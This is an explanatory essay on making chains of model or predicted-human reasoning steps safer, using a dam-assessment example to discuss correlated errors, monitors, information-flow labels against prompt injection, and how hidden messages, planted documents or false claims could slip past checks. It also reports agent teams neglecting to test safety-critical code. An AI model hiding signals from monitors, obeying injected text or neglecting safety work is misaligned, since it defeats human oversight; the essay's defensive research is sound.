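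*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving voters different strategies, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, doesn't work as a way to break up shared mistakes in competition mathematics. Pushkin and Abbé thought using several models was more promising, because different models struggled with largely different moves.

### Votes across different models

Mixing models has been less successful on questions of fact and judgement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compared 15 models with their majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

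*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about what a short text implies. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to only about two independent voters.

| Question set | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
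| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because a researcher can identify the best model only after seeing the right answers. An operator at the dam wouldn't know which predictor to trust, and Kohli notes that earlier work found that panels beat the average judge. But the established methods of combining votes that Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with the right answers available. Retraining one model doesn't produce very different voters either. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

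A simple majority also isn't always the right rule. Approving an unsafe dam does much more harm than delaying a safe one, so the operator might require eight approvals out of nine. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* gives a way to choose how many approvals to require, using votes from 28 models on four tasks. The method accounts for errors that cluster differently on good and bad cases.

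Another option is to judge the reasoning instead of counting answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for many agents reaching the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. Its proposed audit can choose a minority answer if the argument for it is better. The law results suggest there are many cases where this could help. The audit should help with a botched sliding calculation, but the reasoning from a coefficient of 0.8 to a safety factor of 1.5 is valid, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it.

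### Reviewers who don't take responsibility

Christiano's agents also criticise each other's proposals, and the latest evidence on mutual criticism is discouraging. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team aimed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the team had to decide how much safety to give up.

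Programs written by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the pattern across models reversed, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

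The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other's work, and having the manager review everything. Programmers had to revise their work until the reviewer approved it. None of this reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models.

The most effective approach combined a written safety specification from the manager with one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and, for most models, on the news task, though Opus 4.6 teams stayed 8 points behind on the latter.

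Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves things for another to deal with. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the patients it missed or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. A Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements.

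At the dam, for example, one reviewer could confirm that the water pressures follow from the rock report, and another that the safety factor follows from the pressures, without anyone checking whether the drilling took place. But the study used only Claude models, and its tasks involved a trade-off between two stated goals, not a planted error. So it is better evidence about whether reviewers act on a problem than about whether they can spot a false claim.

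### Asking a real person when predictions disagree

In the discussion of attractors in HCH, the commenter who defended imitating people suggested that the AI should ask a real person whenever plausible hypotheses about that person make conflicting predictions. The AI should need to ask less often as it learns more about the person.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) mathematically analyzes an imitator that keeps many candidate models of the person it imitates. It weights each model by its prior probability and how well it has predicted the person's actions so far. For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. It acts with those probabilities and asks the person with the remaining probability.

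Suppose two leading candidates are predicting whether an engineer will approve a report. One gives approval 70% and rejection 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The lower figures are 60% for approval and 30% for rejection, which leaves 10%, so the imitator queries the real engineer 10% of the time. If the candidates instead give approval 95% and 10%, the lower figures are 10% for approval and 5% for rejection, and the imitator queries the engineer 85% of the time. A hostile candidate can't force a disastrous action by itself, because the true model of the engineer gives that action almost no probability and the imitator uses the lower figure.

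The paper proves that any event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge throughout also has a limited probability with the imitator in charge. The proof requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates, which is a strong assumption for any real system.

It might also take far too many questions. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post presenting the result, sketched a simpler version for yes-or-no decisions by a predictable person. Let m be the total prior weight of the hostile candidates and d the weight of the true one. The system asks the person unless the remaining candidates all agree or one side leads by more than m, since the hostile candidates couldn't have produced such a lead.

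At first, it asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each reply eliminates about half the remaining weight. Later, each reply eliminates at least one candidate. The total is roughly log(1/m) + m/d questions. With m = 1% and d = 0.001%, that is a handful of questions at first, then up to about 1,000 more. But another participant thought m/d could easily be 2^100 or more, which is too many questions for an engineer to answer.

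The same participant had other worries:

- Efficient learning methods tend to settle on one hypothesis, and running a great many for every prediction could be ruinously expensive.
- Waiting for an answer isn't always safe, particularly if many systems stop to ask at the same moment. The decision to raise the reservoir can wait for a phone call, but opening the gates during a flood can't.
- A large tree needs a very tight guarantee at each step. With N steps, the number of questions might have to grow at least in proportion to N. For Ought's 10,100 helpers that would mean thousands of questions to real people, which defeats much of the purpose of predicting them. The participant hoped there was a way round this.

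An easy substitute is to run one language model several times and ask a person whenever the answers differ, but disagreement between runs is a poor sign of error. Engineers disagree about whether a safety factor of 1.1 is enough, so an accurate predictor's answers should differ too, and the operator would keep asking about ordinary differences of opinion. The method would also miss widely shared misconceptions, because the answers would match.

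Comparing different models is a better substitute, and Kohli's results give some idea of how well it might work. On 1,000 MNLI questions, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 and were wrong on 29 of those. The majority was wrong on 280 overall. Asking a person about every disagreement would have exposed 251 of those 280 errors, but the person would have had to answer 681 questions, 430 of which the majority had already got right. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so routine work should require asking a person less often. For predictions about a dam, asking a person 681 questions would also be much better than missing 251 errors.

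The person also has to be able to find the answer. A real engineer who reads only the predicted reports may be as convinced that there were fourteen boreholes as the predicted engineers were. To check the number, the engineer would have to ask the owner for the drilling logs.

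## Limiting what a bad step can reach

Checks work only when something looks wrong or somebody knows where to look. An operator can also arrange the work so that a bad report does little damage even if nobody notices it, usually by restricting what one step can pass to another. These restrictions also hinder useful work, which passes through the same channel.

### Running the steps side by side

The most thorough restriction is to never use one step's output as input to another. Hubinger and colleagues propose this for alignment research. The operator divides the problem into parts and runs a separate prediction for each, starting from a fairly likely situation and covering only a short period. This keeps every input probable enough to suggest a human author, which would not be the case if the operator fed generated text back in.

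At the dam, six engineers would each get the owner's records, and none would see another's report. The invented borehole survey, the chatbot style, the flattery or a pattern hidden in the wording could still arise in one engineer's report, but it couldn't spread to the other five. Somebody also has to combine the reports. If another predicted engineer does it, the operator is feeding model outputs back into the model, though only once. If a real engineer does it, the flattery may influence them too.

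Keeping predictions separate rules out serial work. Suppose each prediction covers one month. A hundred predictions then supply a hundred months of labour, but nobody can build on last month's result, so they can't solve a problem that takes ten months of consecutive thought. The fourth engineer needs a water pressure to work out whether the dam slides, and would have to estimate that as well. This is manageable for one dam but not for a long research project. Hubinger and colleagues say that their rule excludes most factored cognition, since a tree works by passing answers upwards. More runs also mean more chances of predicting a deceptive AI, unless the runs are either all safe or all unsafe.

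They suggest that the operator could get help dividing the problem by asking for a document that proposes promising ways to do it. Some predicted text then reaches the other runs through the questions they get. A list of questions is far more probable than a year of finished research, so the risk seems small, but if the plan omitted the spillway, no run would cover it.

A complete ban looks stricter than necessary for a chain of only six engineers, which doesn't have to compress time. An operator can follow the easier half of the advice and run steps in parallel when they don't need each other's answers.

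### Meta-execution

Meta-execution, Paul Christiano's approach to security amplification, passes text between steps but lets each step see only a little of it. A message consists of some text plus pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. A copy that receives "What should the owner do about [1]?" sees those words but not what [1] stands for. It can look at [1], create another copy and ask it a question about [1], or reply. If it looks, it may find only "a report with first section [2] and remaining sections [3]". The copies can therefore handle a long report without any of them reading all of it. Asking a copy a question also leaves the original unchanged, so a text that corrupts one copy doesn't automatically corrupt the rest.

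If a magic phrase makes any reader fail, the copies can represent the sentence containing it as a list of words, with a different copy holding each word. No copy then sees the whole phrase, so an attacker would have to manipulate one of them into writing it.

*universality and security amplification* makes the hope more exact. It defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a certain random procedure produces Q. Half the time, the procedure picks a random question and then one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. A smaller question that could have come from many larger ones is therefore likely, and so has low complexity. "When did [1] happen?" might come from asking whether [1] caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question splits into 16 smaller ones, a smaller question is sure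 to be simpler than its parent when the parent accounts for at most 1/32 of the probability of all the questions it could have come from. Roughly speaking, each split has to throw away five bits of information.

The scheme improves security if the pieces become too simple to carry an attack while they can still be split further. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but unsafe assuming this for a number like 10^30. The messages would therefore have to be extremely short, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 possible two-word messages and more than 10^30 eight-word messages.

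The lower figure is at least testable. One person writing a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so those two million questions could find as many attacks as 100 million random ones.

Splitting text into such small pieces destroys some abilities. If no translator sees a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may be unable to translate French at all. Christiano was willing to lose such abilities if enough copies together could still reason their way to arbitrarily good answers, but he left open whether they could. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

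Meta-execution has a further problem when the chain is made of predicted humans. The operator wants documents that a person would plausibly write, but no profession routinely exchanges notes such as "the assertion that [1] satisfies [2]". A predictor shown one of these notes might reasonably infer that a machine wrote it. Meta-execution would break up the praise and bulleted lists that suggest a chatbot, but its own format could be a stronger sign of machine authorship.

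It should work better against a hidden message, because no copy reads enough of the original wording. A misleading argument gets through unless the copies can judge it piece by piece. The invented fact gets through easily because "0.8" is such a short message.

### Forms and rewriting

A milder restriction lets the engineers read whole documents but limits what they send. The rock engineer might fill in a form with a friction coefficient, its range and the record it came from. Limiting messages this way needn't make the work worse. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic, and found that structured hand-offs with saved records markedly improved accuracy.

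The form has no place for praise or for the remark about timid engineers. It also leaves little room for a hidden message. If the coefficient can run from 0.40 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, its 12 possible values carry about 3.6 bits, compared with 66 bits for the 20-sentence story. That is still enough to signal approval, but the signal must also be a believable coefficient with a believable source.

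An invented number may be harder to catch on a form than in prose. A reader of the full report could wonder why it doesn't mention the fourteen boreholes anywhere else, but on the form an invented 0.8 looks exactly like a measured one. A form also leaves out anything its designer didn't think of, such as an unusual crack in the foundations.

A fresh call could also rewrite each report before the next engineer reads it. This keeps more of the content while replacing wording that might carry a hidden message. But the rewriter has to read the manipulative passage, and if it runs on the same predictor, its prose may sound just as much like a chatbot's. Rewriting also tends to lose hedges, as it did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. It seems safer to have an ordinary program copy the numbers and hedges, and to have the predictor rewrite only the explanation.

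### Sending the source along with the claim

None of this deals with a short, plausible falsehood. For that, a later step needs to know where the claim came from.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through five steps, each of which had to write a concise summary for the next. They used five small open-weight models. In one version, each step received only the previous summary. In the other, it received a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and its history. The table compares the text after the fifth step with the original claim.

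| | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, one model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported additions, one model throughout | 31% | 2% |
| Unsupported additions, five different models | 59% | 3% |

These are large effects, but the record didn't make the claims more accurate. It preserved unsupported claims almost perfectly, so the sixth engineer would still read about the fourteen boreholes, along with a note that nobody had confirmed them. That is still a big improvement on a chain that drops the word "probably". Cao and Dou didn't separate the effects of the record's parts, and some of the gain may come from the format, which could lead a model to copy the claim instead of rephrasing it. They also didn't test whether a later step relies less on a claim marked as unsupported.

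The models sometimes damaged the record itself. Mistral, fourth in the mixed chain, returned a complete and correct record only 64.6% of the time. An operator can avoid this by having a program keep the records, so predictors never have to copy them.

Labels also need to carry over when a claim changes form, as when the friction coefficient is used to calculate a safety factor, and simple copying doesn't ensure this. Information-flow control, an idea from computer security, does so by giving every result the labels of all its inputs. If the coefficient is labeled "unconfirmed", the safety factor is too, and so is the recommendation based on it.

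Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built a small programming language for AI agents on this principle. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text that it was only supposed to read. They proved a limit on how labelled inputs can influence outputs that don't carry the label, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, but it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. In a test where an agent handled banking tasks, their system resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

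Such labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, a leading earlier system. Suppose a program starts with rich = true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. They also report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness, while their own system, which always enforces its policies, does about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL does without the checks.

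Labels spread quickly because anything in a conversation might affect every later word a language model writes, so the programming language gives a conversation the combined labels of all its messages. If a predicted engineer reads one unconfirmed figure, everything they write afterwards is suspect, and a chain of six engineers could soon have the same warning on every sentence. A program can limit this in two ways. It can read the doubtful material in a side conversation that it then discards, and it can remove a label through an explicit step that leaves a record for auditors. At the dam, that step could be a real engineer confirming the drilling logs.

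Separating data from instructions doesn't protect a step whose job is to form an opinion. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the remaining problem judgment manipulation. An agent that reviews a paper or ranks products has to read the material, which can sway its verdict without containing a single instruction. The sixth engineer has the same problem. An owner's letter about mounting losses contains no instructions, and labeling it as the owner's won't stop it from influencing the engineer's judgment.

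Developers can instead train a model to resist instructions in its data, but this may reduce its performance even more. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that the ordinary Llama-3 model completed 45.4% of agent tasks within two steps, compared with 28.9% after training with one such defence, SecAlign. Such training would also make the model less of a pure predictor, since real engineers sometimes follow instructions they find in a document.

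### Blocking a claim and rerunning what used it

A record of sources is much more useful when it can be used to stop a false claim from spreading. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. When they stated the claim bluntly, it rarely reached the final result in more than 12% of runs. When they added a phrase such as "per company policy", or presented the claim as an emergency security fix, it reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

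The defence splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones, but blocks any that contradict them and returns the message to the agent that wrote it, along with the conflicting evidence. The operator chooses whether to verify all the remaining, uncertain claims, only those from agents that many others rely on, or none. The defence tags unverified claims and passes them on without adding them to the graph. The table gives averages over three frameworks.

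| Defence | False claim kept out | Kept out, with a usable result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim graph, uncertain claims only tagged | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim graph, key agents' claims verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim graph, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

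The guard that checked whole messages succeeded mostly by stopping the work. Working with single claims lets the system remove one bad sentence and keep the rest. Gaining the last few percentage points requires verifying everything, which takes nearly three times as many tokens as tagging.

The system depended on blocking. When Xie and colleagues kept the screening but removed the blocking and sending back, the system kept the false claim out of only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Any design that attaches labels and relies on later steps to act on them may have the same weakness.

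The results were weaker in one framework where a central agent directs the others. There, claims framed as emergencies still got through in about 23% of runs under every setting. The verification also used a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves. Nobody has a knowledge base like that for one old dam, so the borehole survey would probably stay uncertain until a person looked into it.

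Once someone finds a fault, a graph of claims shows which steps to repeat. If the friction coefficient is wrong, the operator reruns the sliding calculation and the recommendation, and keeps the flood estimates. Tracing a bad recommendation back to its cause is harder. Suppose it rests on forty true claims. The record shows which claims the sixth engineer had available, but not which ones determined the decision. The problem is worse in a tree of tiny questions, because nobody saw enough of the argument to recognise where it went wrong.

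Research on tracking sources also remains piecemeal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that tests the complete path from a source to a final answer and no established guarantee against tampering with the records.

### Where to put a gate

A gate is a check between two steps that can stop, repair or flag an output before anyone uses it. The most reliable gate is a program that can determine whether the output is correct. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs, which might be safe even if a hostile AI wrote them. They doubted this would help much, because people didn't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and because the checker may have weaknesses, especially if a person also reads the output. A program can recompute 0.8 × 1,500 / 800, but checking whether anyone drilled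 fourteen holes requires a gate with access to outside facts, such as the owner's archive, or a person who can telephone the driller.

Errors are easier to catch at early gates because the original claim is still there to check, which is why Singh and Pawar's planted errors were easiest to find at the start. An early catch also leaves less to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second round of one team's work, they found an average of one round of contaminated text, compared with 3.9 at the sixth. The amount to clean up is almost bound to grow with time, and these figures don't measure whether a late correction succeeds.

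But an early check happens before it is clear which claims will matter. The rock report may contain forty figures, only one of which, a coefficient, determines whether the dam slides. The final reviewer can tell which figure matters but no longer has it. Attaching sources solves much of this problem, because the reviewer can trace the safety factor back to the coefficient and request that one record.

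In a tree, gates between levels can greatly reduce contamination. If a gate replaces a share g of bad answers with sound ones before anyone reads them, the pass-through rate s falls to s(1 − g). In the earlier tree with five helpers per person (b = 5) and s = 0.5, a gate that catches 80% of bad answers lowers s to 0.1, and contamination at the top falls from 32% to 0.2%. A gate that catches 60% lowers b·s only to 1, so contamination still rises slowly with each level. These figures assume that the gate catches every kind of fault equally well. Mistakes it can never recognise multiply as they would without a gate.

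How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a central manager, Xie and colleagues found that an error starting with the manager reached every agent, while one starting with an ordinary worker reached 10–16% of them. An operator who can check only some steps should check those that the most other steps depend on.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, tested a gate in which a monitoring model reviews the output of selected high-risk steps while later steps continue. If the monitor finds an error and is confident enough, the system restores the state saved before that step, adds a diagnosis to the instructions, and reruns the step and everything after it. They tested this with two small models on arithmetic, general knowledge, programming and sentence writing. The scores below are averages across these four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

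| Model doing the work | Model monitoring it | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.699 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.699 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.581 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.581 | 0.585 |

The first row shows a relative gain of 6.5%. The monitor added no time on the arithmetic problems, which took an average of 15.0 seconds with it and 15.6 seconds without it. When Qwen monitored itself, the average rose to 22.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues recommend using a different model as the monitor, but the evidence is mixed. Llama gained far more when Qwen monitored it than when it monitored itself, but Qwen is also the better model. The choice of monitor hardly affected Qwen's score.

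Part of the gain from monitoring only made up for accuracy lost by dividing the work into steps. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 0.681 answering alone, 0.640 with the work divided into steps, and 0.699 with monitoring added.

Rerunning a step also requires care about what the new attempt reads. COCO shows the model its failed output along with the diagnosis. This feedback lowered the average score on two of the tests from 0.690 to 0.683 when the model didn't reason in writing first, and raised it from 0.715 to 0.722 when it did. The differences are small, but they fit the finding by Cheng and colleagues that wrong drafts bias new attempts towards them.

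The monitor has no source of facts outside the workflow, so it would probably accept the borehole survey. Liang and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle systematic errors and that its design assumes agents make errors independently.

### Six engineers and a dam, redesigned

Suppose the operator rebuilds the chain with these measures.

- A program numbers every document in the owner's records. The engineers consult the documents themselves, so the summary at the start of the old chain is no longer needed.
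- Three predicted engineers work in parallel on the rock, the water pressure, and floods and earthquakes. None sees another's report.
- Each fills in a form with values, ranges and document numbers. A program checks that every document exists and contains the value, and a real engineer follows up anything that fails.
- A program calculates the safety factor against sliding and attaches the sources of each input.
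- A last predicted engineer reads the forms and the calculation, looks up whatever documents they want, and writes a recommendation. A real engineer decides whether to accept it.

The longest run of predictions that depend on each other is now two instead of six.

The invented survey fails at the first gate because the form requires a document number and no such document exists. The real engineer calls the owner and learns that nobody ever drilled. The operator reruns the rock step with a note saying so and leaves out the old figure. The form now gives a range of 0.5 to 0.8, based on the type of rock and labeled "not measured". The resulting safety factor is between 0.94 and 1.5 and has the same label. A dam with a factor below 1 slides, so the last engineer has good reason to ask for drilling before anyone raises the water level.

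A subtler false claim could still get through. The archive might contain a genuine test of rock from a quarry across the valley, with a coefficient of 0.8. If the rock engineer cites that test for the foundations, a check would confirm that the document exists and the number matches. Only somebody who reads the test and knows the site would notice that the rock came from elsewhere.

If the predictor writes the rock report like a chatbot, the form removes the praise and the offer to expand on any section. The other two engineers never see the report, so their calls start with the original low probability of an AI author, and an engineering firm would plausibly produce a data sheet. The rock values could still be generic. If something in the operator's own instructions suggests a machine author, every call starts with the same problem and none of these measures helps.

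The flattery and the impatient owner disappear in the same way, but a manipulative author can also mislead by choosing which evidence to cite. If the archive holds four tests, with coefficients of 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the form cites only the 0.8, every automatic check still passes. To catch this, the operator could have a second rock engineer work separately, or have a program list the relevant documents that a form leaves out.

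The redesign makes one kind of manipulation easier. In the old chain, only the first engineer read the owner's records. Now all four predicted engineers read them, so a persuasive letter planted in the archive reaches each of them directly. This wider exposure is worth accepting if the records are trustworthy, because the engineers no longer depend on one summary. But when an adversary can add documents, the operator should give each engineer only those their task requires.

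The form removes the wording of any message hidden in the rock report. Rounding the coefficient to the nearest 0.05 leaves only a few values that could carry a signal, and the program that calculates the safety factor has no associations for a signal to exploit. But the last engineer reads the forms, so a signal could still get through in the choice of value, though that value would have to pass the check against the documents.

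The form's main drawback is that it has no box for the crack in the foundations, which the rock engineer may notice in an old photograph. Adding a box for other observations would let the engineer report the crack, but it would also let through the flattery, the chatbot prose and 66 bits of hidden message. One compromise is to send the contents of that box only to the real engineer, who can check the photograph and, if the crack is there, describe it to the last predicted engineer in their own words.
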